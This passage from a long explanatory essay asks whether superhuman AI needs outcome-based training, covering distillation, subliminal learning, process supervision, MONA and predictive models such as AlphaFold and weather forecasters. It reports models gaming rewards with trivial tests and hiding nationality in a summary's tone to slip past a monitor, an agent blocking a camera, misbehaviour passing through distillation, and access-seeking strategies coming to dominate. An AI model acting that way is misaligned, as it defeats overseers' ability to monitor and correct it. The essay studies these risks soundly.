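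When the researchers used a much larger teacher that scored 59.7%, the best 4-billion-parameter student reached 45.3%, so students trained this way do not surpass their teachers in general. The student beat an equal-sized teacher by continuing in the direction that rewards had already moved the model. Pushing further, with λ at 1.5, sometimes made the student worse. The researchers suspect that the student was exploiting tokens for which the comparison gave misleadingly large scores.

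Even ordinary on-policy distillation can go wrong in this way. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a pairing of models in which the teacher gave higher scores to worse responses and the student's training collapsed. Thinking Machines Lab called the method's score "unhackable" because a high score always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. But that probability can be a poor guide to whether a response is right once the student writes text unlike anything the teacher would write.

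### The teacher's training

The teachers in these experiments gained much of their skill from rewards for correct answers, given either to them or to a model they had learned from. Distillation therefore still depends on outcome-based training done earlier. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion from its own comparison, and added that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

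A developer without a stronger teacher could let a model teach itself. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as the solution to the problem. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models that reason at length before answering and found that it made them worse at long chains of reasoning.

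So the second premise still holds as a claim about where new skill comes from. The argument's conclusion is less certain, because it concerns the systems people build and use. If a student can copy a teacher's skill without its motives, developers could train the teacher in a closed environment, use it only to produce or grade solutions, and release the student. They would still have to guard the teacher and train a new one for each advance that copying could not supply. But outcome-based training would then shape one confined model instead of the millions of copies in use.

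### Whether motives travel with skills

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a reason for doubt, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, train a student model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. In some cases, it names cats far more often than it did before training. In other versions, students trained on numbers, code or reasoning from a badly behaved teacher began to behave badly too.

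Cloud and colleagues attributed this to a shared starting point. If the student and teacher began with the same weights, a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for the feature of the numbers that carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in a set of OLMo models. The signal can be as slight as a tendency to write some numbers more often than others, which a reader checking the data for mentions of cats would not find.

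Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on training a small LoRA adapter of the right size, and that it disappears when researchers update all the weights. It also depends on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training and in 13% when there were no instructions, compared with 9% before training. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model after updating all its weights.

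They also found hidden transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was much weaker. Among Pythia students that named the animal more often than every comparison student did, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed. In larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for any of three animals. Using a student unrelated to the teacher is therefore a fairly good precaution against hidden transfer.

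Most developers distil a model back into an earlier version of itself. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether this can pass on harmful behaviour. They trained teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then had those teachers train students on harmless prompts. The teachers and students started from the same well-behaved model. Under on-policy distillation, the students wrote all the training text themselves, yet they picked up the misbehaviour more strongly than students that imitated the teacher's text. Filtering the text can't prevent this, because the trait passes through the teacher's grades. The researchers could undo it by training the student on well-behaved examples or with a well-behaved teacher.

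None of these experiments involved an instrumental drive. Such a drive may not need a hidden channel to reach the student, because it would partly show in the teacher's behaviour. If a teacher's successful solutions include taking more computer access than a task calls for, a student that imitates them learns to do the same. Filters miss some cases of this kind. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), about 1.2% of the teacher's solutions still contained reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) after filtering. Askin and colleagues also cite a study of a production training system in which removing reward-hacking episodes from the data did not remove the misbehaviour that the hacking had led to.

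If, as MIRI argues, a tendency to get around obstacles is part of what makes the teacher good at long projects, no filter could remove that tendency and leave the skill intact. This seems unlikely to matter for a proof or a short program, because a reader can learn the proof without learning why its author wanted it. Nobody has tested whether it matters for running a company.

### Editing the record and starting again

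One proposal from online discussions of AI safety tries to remove the motives by breaking the link between teacher and student. It has four steps:

1. Pretrain a model, then use reinforcement learning to make it good at reasoning and using tools.
2. Collect its successful rollouts, and have people or a trusted model edit them. The editors discard anything deceptive or right for the wrong reasons, and restore some variety.
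3. Add the edited rollouts to the pretraining data.
4. Pretrain a new model from the beginning on the enlarged collection, and repeat.

Every released model would then have been trained only by imitation. Research on subliminal learning gives this some support. A new model with new random weights has little in common with the teacher, and hidden transfer between such models is weak, though not zero. Askin and colleagues also note that hidden transfer has survived paraphrasing of the data.

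The editors are the bigger problem. They have to recognize a bad motive in work that may be beyond their ability, and cut it without cutting the step that made the solution succeed. Their task also gets harder with each cycle. Reinforcement learning produces successful rollouts, the editors remove the objectionable ones they notice, and the next model learns from the rest, so objectionable strategies that work and escape notice accumulate. Pretraining a frontier model again for every cycle would also be very expensive, so a company in a race might edit the data but continue training from the existing weights, which would give up the protection of a fresh start.

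### Imitating only the attempts that succeeded

The editing proposal keeps only successful rollouts, so it may not be imitation at all. In many similar training methods, the model makes many attempts, a program discards the failures, and the model learns to imitate the rest. *Agent Q* (2024) calls this family of methods reinforced fine-tuning.

For a single problem with a 0-or-1 reward, the relationship to reinforcement learning is easy to work out. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces attempt y, and let R(y) be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which is the gradient

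∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

Failures have a reward of zero, so they drop out of the average. If P is the share of attempts that succeed, what remains is

∇E[R] = P × E[∇log π(y), averaged over successful attempts only]

The average on the right is the gradient for imitating the successes. Reinforcement learning and filtered imitation therefore move the weights in the same direction and differ only in step size, with imitation's step 100 times as large at a success rate of 1%. GRPO also makes failures less likely, but subtracting a fixed amount from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged.

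The match is exact only while the attempts come from the model in its current state. After that, Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe imitation of the filtered data as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound follows from the fact that x is never less than 1 + ln x. If μ(y) is the probability that the old model gave an attempt, and the average runs over the old model's attempts, then

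new success rate ≥ average of R(y) × [1 + ln(π(y)/μ(y))]

The only part of the bound that depends on the new model is ln π(y) for successful attempts, so training the new model to imitate them raises the bound. Suppose there is only one correct answer and the old model gave it 10% of the time. If the new model gives it 20% of the time, the bound guarantees 17%, but if the new model gives it 90% of the time, the bound guarantees only 32%. The old data become a poorer guide as the model improves. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the related point that training on successes alone keeps a model close to the one that made the attempts, which limits how much it can improve before it needs to generate new ones.

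Almost any training can be written as reinforcement learning, so being able to write filtered imitation that way doesn't show that it trains on outcomes. *On the Generalization of SFT* shows that imitating a fixed set of examples is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a peculiar implicit reward, and Yang and colleagues prove something similar for on-policy distillation. By that standard, even pretraining on novels would count as training on outcomes. A more useful test is whether information about how attempts turned out determines what the model copies.

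By that test the amount of selection matters, and a single filter may add very little. *Harness-Zero* (2026) trained a model on records of spreadsheet tasks done with a teacher's help. The model scored 44.0% when trained on only the successful records and 43.0% when trained on all of them. Nearly all the benefit came from the teacher. When the model imitated only its own successes, it did 9 to 16 points worse across three kinds of task, because it mostly practised what it could already do.

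### What repetition does

Suppose a model's usual approach to a type of task succeeds 20% of the time. In 0.1% of its attempts, the model first obtains more computer access than the task calls for, and those attempts succeed 40% of the time. Developers collect the successes, train the model to imitate them, and repeat this on new tasks. If the model copies perfectly, each round doubles the odds of the access-seeking approach relative to the usual one. Its share of attempts is 0.2% after one round, which nobody would notice, but 51% after ten rounds and 99.9% after twenty.

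Each round in this process trains the model to imitate real examples, and no step rewards it. Yet a strategy that almost never appeared in the original data has become dominant because it worked, which is how outcome-based training is supposed to produce instrumental drives. A single round is closer to what people do when they publish proofs that hold and software that runs. Human writing is already a selection of successes, and training on it is still imitation if a developer filters it once more.

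Selection still builds up when each round of imitation restarts from the original weights, because the selected examples carry over in the data. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, starts each round from the same base model and adds the newest successes to the old ones. Keeping the old examples only slows the shift towards whatever works best. After these rounds, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

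AlphaGo Zero is a harder case to classify. DeepMind published this program in 2017, and it learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its network contains a move predictor, which gives each move a probability, and an evaluator, which estimates who will win. Before each move the program uses both to explore about 1,600 continuations. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, training minimizes

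(z − v)² − Σ s(a) log p(a)

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the evaluator's estimate. For each move a, s(a) is the share of the search devoted to it and p(a) is the predictor's probability. The sum over moves is the formula for ordinary distillation, with the predictor as the student and the same network plus a search as the teacher. Winning a game never directly makes the predictor's moves more likely.

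After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had no superhuman player to imitate at first, but each version of the network played slightly better with search than without it, and the next version learned to play that well without searching. Search improved play because it favoured positions that the evaluator rated highly, and the evaluator had learned from who won. Without that information, the search would have had no basis for preferring one move to another. AlphaGo Zero's predictor therefore learned by imitation, but as part of a process that optimizes outcomes, so the process as a whole counts as outcome-based training.

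The same test sorts the other schemes.

| Scheme | What decides what the model copies | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all of a teacher's solutions | The teacher | Imitation |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities | Imitation |
| One round of copying successes | A check of results, applied once | Imitation, slightly tilted towards what works |
| Many rounds of copying a model's own successes | A check of results, applied to each new version | Outcome-based training |
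| Many cycles of editing rollouts and retraining | Results, then the editors | Outcome-based training with a filter |
| AlphaGo Zero's move predictor | A search guided by past wins and losses | Outcome-based training |

Some methods fall between copying a teacher and training on outcomes. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) uses on-policy distillation but ignores the teacher whenever the teacher's overall score disagrees with a check of the answer, so outcomes determine which parts of the teacher's guidance the model learns from.

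The number of rounds at which imitation ends depends on how much better one strategy works than another. A strategy that doubles the success rate gains about a thousandfold over the alternative in ten rounds, while one that raises it by a tenth needs about 73 rounds to gain as much. The count also has to include the teacher's training. If a student copies once from a teacher that had thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, the strategies it copies have already been through all of that selection.

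## Rewarding steps instead of results

In process supervision, a supervisor looks at each step of a model's work and rewards the steps that seem good, whatever result they lead to. If a model copies from an answer sheet, a program that checks only the answer gives it full marks, but a supervisor who sees the copying gives it none.

Rewarding steps could also help a model learn. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, a supervisor can still reward one whose first six steps were correct. A supervisor can even reward a good step that they would never have thought of and so could not have demonstrated. If rewarding steps were enough to produce superhuman AI, the premise that only optimizing outcomes can do so would be false.

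### Approval and prediction

Researchers use the name for two things. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a step's score can indicate whether the step itself is correct, or it can estimate how much the step contributes to a correct final answer.

Estimates of a step's contribution usually come from rollouts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method in which a model finishes the problem many times from a given step, and a program counts how often the answer is right. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This takes little labor because nobody has to judge the steps, but a step in which the model looked at the answer sheet would score 1.0.

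Such scores are outcome-based training paid in instalments. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is 20% at the start, 50% after one step, 40% after two and 100% after three. If each step earns the change in that chance, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8. The intermediate chances always cancel:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − Vₙ₋₁) = R − V₀

Here V is the chance of success after each step, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The starting chance V₀ is the same for every attempt, so the behaviour that earns the most reward for its steps also earns the most for its final answer. Rewarding steps removes the pressure that comes from outcomes only if the reward is a supervisor's own judgement of each step.

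That judgement is hardest to get for the tasks where it matters most. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when a model acts as an agent, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate the action's quality from the eventual outcome.

### School arithmetic and competition mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of rewarding steps and rewarding results in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems and measured how often its final answer was wrong and, when the answer was right, how often the written reasoning contained a mistake. For example, one model reached the right number of face masks using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

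| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a judge trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a judge trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Rewarding right answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but much worse reasoning. Surprisingly, in the last row, a judge trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right did as well as one trained on human labels of each step. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, so it had apparently learned to recognize sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad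 steps seldom lead to right answers. In other kinds of work, a bad step such as manipulating a user can lead to a high rating.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected far more human judgements for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained one judge on these labels and another on final answers. A version of GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems, and each judge picked the one it scored highest. The judge trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the judge trained on answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two judges were trained on different sets of solutions, but the step-trained judge also did better in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions.

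Lightman and colleagues called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. However, they never used either judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed only that one judge was better at choosing among finished solutions. The labelling also relied partly on outcomes, because the labellers knew the correct final answer to each problem, and a program had already found that most of the solutions they saw ended in a wrong answer.

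### Why reasoning models went back to final answers

DeepSeek tried step-level judges while developing R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Intermediate steps are also hard to check, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are expensive. And a model in training learns to exploit a learned judge, which developers must then keep retraining. The final R1-Zero recipe rewarded only correct answers and a required format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that judging every step might have kept the model from learning to go back and correct itself.

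Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, describe training on verifiable rewards as a standard part of development by April 2026. Rewarding steps instead had produced discouraging results. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that models learned to put a whole solution into a single step, or to answer a mathematics problem with "Thank you." The remedy was to check the final answer as well. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that models trained only on step scores could earn nearly perfect scores while getting more than 96% of their answers wrong.

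In these failures, fairly small neural networks stood in for a supervisor, and a careful person would not have approved of "Thank you." But nobody can read the millions of steps in a large training run, so process supervision at that scale needs a stand-in.

Researchers have returned to grading reasoning in tasks where checking the final answer isn't enough. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on grades for the rigour of whole proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label individual steps, then uses those labels to train a judge that can read ordinary mathematical prose. Lean accepts a step because it follows from what came before, whether or not it helps complete the proof, so training on its labels is process supervision in the strict sense.

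### When the written reasoning is decoration

Yu and colleagues studied how outcome rewards affect a model's reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at every point and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is just as likely wherever they cut, the reasoning made no difference to it. They also gave the reasoning to a second model, once with the question and once without, to see whether the reasoning alone was enough to determine an answer.

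Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards only for correct answers, improved its accuracy. But its reasoning came to influence the answer less in 19 of the 40 tasks, and became less sufficient to establish the answer in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

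This is a problem for process supervision too. If the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, a supervisor who approves those steps isn't supervising whatever produced the answer. At this scale, the problem can be fixed. Having the model imitate a little good reasoning before the reward training raised both measures, and so did an extra reward for reasoning that mattered to the answer, without any loss of accuracy. The puzzles were often easy enough to solve without reasoning, which is less likely to be true of the problems frontier models work on.

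### MONA

Rewarding approved steps can still encourage long-range scheming if training adds the rewards up. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

reward now + expected total of later rewards

An action that earns nothing itself therefore gets credit if it makes later approval easier to win. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method maximizes

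reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

In practice it works like this:

1. The model takes one step.
2. An overseer scores the step, including how much it seems likely to help later, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of that score alone.
4. The model takes its next step, and no reward from that step flows back to the earlier one.

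The model can still carry out long plans, but training only encourages plans in which every step looked good to the overseer in advance. According to a theorem in the paper, an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while an agent under MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate ones. MONA therefore removes the credit for preparation that, according to the relocation claim, causes instrumental drives.

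The Google DeepMind researchers tested the method in three settings. In one, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned points for passing those tests. An automatic judge scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Suppose the judge gives both easy and thorough tests 0.9, and the program then earns 1.0 on the easy ones and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the easy tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.5. MONA credits both with only the judge's 0.9. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that did badly on a hidden set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

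In another setting, a model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

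The last setting was a grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. Blocking the camera is a small example of an instrumental drive, because it earns nothing until later. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on results. In the loan task, they had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval score. The summaries soon carried hidden information about nationality again, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. This small experiment confirms that scoring steps by their results brings back the pressure from outcomes.

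MONA will almost always get less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers think a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because no human overseer could have foreseen its value. In the grid, an agent with a poor overseer had to look further ahead to do the task well, and looking further ahead made blocking the camera more likely. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns memorized answers, and an agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

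### Can a model outperform its approver?

The main objection to rewarding steps is that supervisors can't reward a good step if they don't recognize it as good. Silver and Sutton make this argument against training on human judgement.

Another theorem in *MONA* shows that the limit is higher than for imitation. Suppose the approval for each action equals how well an expert would do if they took over after it. A model that always takes the action with the highest approval will do at least as well as the expert in every situation, and may do better. For example, a chess player might know fairly accurately how often they win from a given position and still choose moves carelessly. A model trained on their estimates would avoid the careless moves.

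The theorem assumes that the expert's estimates are right, but people usually learn to make such estimates by seeing results. The researchers also prove that with perfect foresight MONA finds the best strategy for the measured reward. If that reward has a loophole, the best strategy exploits it. MONA is safer only because the overseer's approval reflects what the overseer wants and understands, which also limits MONA.

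One reply to the objection is that judging is easier than doing. *DeepSeekMath-V2* is the best evidence for this. Experts graded proofs as rigorous, nearly right or fatally flawed, and the researchers trained a model to judge proofs by predicting those grades. This model could earn full marks by guessing the right grade and inventing flaws, so they trained a second model to check whether its criticisms were real, which is easier than finding flaws. In the last two rounds of training, the two kinds of check together replaced human graders entirely.

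The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Training on judgements of reasoning, without an answer key, contributed to this result. But the contestants had limited time, while the model could revise a pool of 64 proofs for up to 16 rounds. The model was also built from one that had already learned from mathematical reasoning data, some of which probably came from models trained on outcomes. And although it beat the students at finding proofs, the experts who checked those proofs could still follow them.

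A proof also contains everything needed to judge it. Experts who looked at AlphaGo's move 37 could see the whole board and still thought it was a mistake, because its value depended on what would happen later. Decisions in running a company are more like move 37 than like a proof.

### Supervisors with help

In 2014, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. The overseer doesn't need to have come up with the action. The agent has no goal of its own that would give it a reason to gather resources the overseer wouldn't want it to have.

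Christiano later proposed amplification, which is meant to let the overseer's judgement improve as the agent does. The overseer breaks a hard question into parts and gives each part to a copy of the current agent. If the overseer is judging a plan for a new drug, one copy might check the chemistry, another the statistics and another the law. Developers then train a new agent to match the combined judgement, and the overseer uses copies of the new agent for harder questions. Uesato and colleagues mention amplification, and debates between AI systems in front of a human judge, as ways to keep process supervision competitive when people can't understand the work unaided.

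Amplification works only on questions that can be divided into parts someone can judge. Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, so consulting more copies may not reveal an error. An agent that searches hard for highly rated actions may find ones that the overseer rates too highly. This is less of a danger for a model that only imitates people.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe, and their ranking shows how help with producing approval can bring outcomes back into training.

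| How the overseer decides whether to approve | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer has to see why the step helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may favour a cheat without mentioning it |
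| Finishes the task in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the AI finish the task in reality | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the loan task, a trader in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high score, and bet on it. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it was good.

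### Many small steps

A supervisor who can't foresee a result may still be able to judge each step towards it. Uesato and colleagues had a model propose 96 versions of each step and kept the one that a judge scored highest. A ten-step solution in which every step is the best of 96 would turn up by chance about once in 7 × 10¹⁹ attempts, so modest judgements of single steps can produce a solution that sampling whole solutions would almost never find. Lean also checked each step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026, yet Alpöge expected its use of theta lifts to astonish other mathematicians.

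But an acceptable step isn't always a useful one. Early in their project, Lightman and colleagues let solutions continue from steps that the labellers had accepted. Many got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made hardly any progress. A mathematician proving a theorem can choose among thousands of valid next steps, and a supervisor has to know which of them help prove it. Approval can't distinguish between two steps that look equally good and differ only in what happens fifty steps later, but training on outcomes eventually can.

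How often this happens in valuable work is unknown. No published experiment has taken a model past the best human experts on a long task by rewarding approved steps alone. MONA's experiments with language models had two steps each, and its only longer test was the grid. A convincing test would train a base model on months of simulated work, such as running a business, with forecasts by assisted overseers as the only rewards. Comparing that model with one trained on the profits would show how much worse the safer method performs. If the gap stayed small as the models grew, superhuman AI would not need outcome-based training in practice. If it widened once the overseers could no longer understand the work, that would support Silver and Sutton.

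## Superhuman abilities that need no training on outcomes

A model that learns by imitation doesn't have to imitate humans. Nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its chemical sequence, but laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins, and a model can learn to match those measurements. Even if a model could never surpass what it imitates, this one would be limited only to the accuracy of the measurements.

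Whether superhuman ability requires training on outcomes therefore depends on the kind of ability. Machines might work faster than people or in greater numbers, know more than anyone, predict better, produce better designs, or act successfully on their own for longer.

### Speed, copies and breadth

An AI's speed and the number of copies that can run at once depend mostly on hardware. Suppose a model that imitates a competent translator writes 75 words a second. In one minute it produces what someone typing 40 words a minute would need almost two hours to type, and its owner can run ten thousand copies without further training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that even an AI that only imitates human ways of thinking could outperform people for such reasons. But the copies share the original's mistakes and any limit on its ability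 to form new concepts.

Models gain broad abilities from pretraining on the writing of millions of people. Bengio and colleagues count mastering 200 languages among AI's existing superhuman abilities. A model that imitates different experts can also outperform each of them by combining what they know.

### Protein structures

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The program's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best entrant.

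AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and related sequences from other species, and outputs a position for each atom. DeepMind trained it to reduce the difference between these positions and measured ones from a public archive of roughly 170,000 structures. DeepMind also used a kind of self-imitation. It had an early version predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained on the predictions in which the model was most confident, because nobody knew which were right.

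AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Boltz-2, an open model from 2025, was also trained on laboratory measurements to predict how strongly a molecule will bind. In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs reported that its successor to AlphaFold 3 had more than doubled that model's accuracy on a hard test, but didn't publish the training method.

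### The weather

Weather allows a more direct comparison with people, because professional forecasters publish their own predictions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the design behind DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction as the current state and repeats until it has covered 15 days. Random numbers fed into the network make each run slightly different, so many runs give a range of possible weather.

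In training, the network makes two forecasts, and a program scores them against the recorded weather:

score = average error of the two forecasts − half the gap between them

Lower scores are better. If the recorded temperature is 23 degrees, forecasts of 20 and 24 have an average error of 2 and a gap of 4, so they score 2 minus half of 4, or 0. Two forecasts of 22 score 1, because they are both off by 1 degree and have no gap between them to reflect uncertainty. Over many cases, the network scores best when its forecasts vary as much as the weather does.

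The researchers trained four such networks, each with about 180 million parameters, on weather data up to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023. Together they beat GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, on 99.9% of the quantities measured, by 6.5% on average. GenCast had already outperformed the leading physics-based system.

The training records are reconstructions of past weather, made by fitting a physics-based model to observations, so the demonstrator is partly a computer program. But the records show what happened, which a forecaster has to predict. A model trained to copy old forecasts would have inherited their errors. Google has since reduced its reliance on reconstructions. WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, takes in live satellite observations and trains directly on weather-station data.

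To forecast hurricanes, DeepMind added records of almost 5,000 historical storms to its model's training data. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center compared the model with its own forecasters over the 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that in the Atlantic the model predicted storms' positions slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it excelled from two to five days ahead. The forecasters had begun using AI models that season, so they could often consult the model's output when making the official forecasts.

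The gap grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through early September the model's position errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. On wind strength, the model only matched the forecasters, and a method that combines and corrects several models did better than either. Part of the difference in position errors arises because forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid large swings from one forecast to the next, since people planning an evacuation need steady advice.

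The advantage extends beyond hurricanes and beyond DeepMind. The European weather centre (ECMWF) put an AI system into daily use in July 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures (ECMWF, 2025). *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds that AI models have the advantage even when temperatures go beyond anything in the past weather they learned from.

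### Predicting text and experiments

Pretraining also made language models superhuman at the task it trains them on, predicting the next token. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token in passages from the web. People were right about 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right about half the time, and even its smallest version beat them. People rarely practise this task and have little use for it, so the result matters mainly because it shows that imitating human writing can produce a skill the writers lack.

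BrainBench, published by Luo and colleagues in 2024, tested a more useful ability, identifying the real results of neuroscience studies. Each question showed two versions of a recent paper's summary, one with the real result and one with a plausible but false result. A model's answer was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. Fifteen language models averaged 81% correct, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. Experts who knew the most about the relevant subfield reached 66%.

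Base models did better on BrainBench than the same models after further training for conversation. This ability therefore came from imitation, and the later training slightly damaged it. Scientific papers contain experimental results as well as their authors' opinions, so a model that learns to predict them learns partly from the natural world. Choosing between two finished summaries, as BrainBench requires, is still much easier than thinking of the experiment.

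### Results as labels and results as consequences

All these predictors learned from results, and a sceptic could call that training on outcomes. The important difference is whether the model's output can affect the result. In prediction, the result is a label. Training minimizes

loss(f(x), y)

where x is the input, f(x) is the model's prediction and y is what happened. Since y is the same whatever the model predicts, the model can reduce its loss only by predicting better. When training rewards a model's effects on the world, it maximizes

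reward(s(a))

where a is an action and s(a) is the situation that the action brings about. A model that predicts a room's temperature can't warm the room. A model that controls the heating and earns a reward when the thermometer reads 23 degrees can warm the room, and if it can move the thermometer, it can also hold it over a lamp.

The weather models show that this difference matters even when training gives credit for preparation. In the last stage of training, Alet and colleagues ran their network for up to eight steps and adjusted its early predictions partly according to the errors in later ones. Early predictions therefore got credit for what they made possible later, which is the kind of credit that produces instrumental drives according to the relocation claim. But an early prediction could affect only the network's own later inputs. The recorded weather stayed the same, so training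 could not reward the network for influencing anything beyond those inputs.

A prediction can change the outcome when people act on it. For example, if a model forecasts that a bank will fail, the bank's customers may read the forecast and withdraw their money, causing the failure. If developers release several versions of the model and keep the one with the best record, they may select a version whose forecasts are self-fulfilling, even if no version intends this.

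*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called consequence-invariance, under which training may depend only on a fixed set of data and the developers' starting assumptions. If a forecast affects events, developers can record what happened and use it as data for a later model, but they may not use it to reward the model that made the forecast or to choose between versions of that model.

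### Forecasting contests

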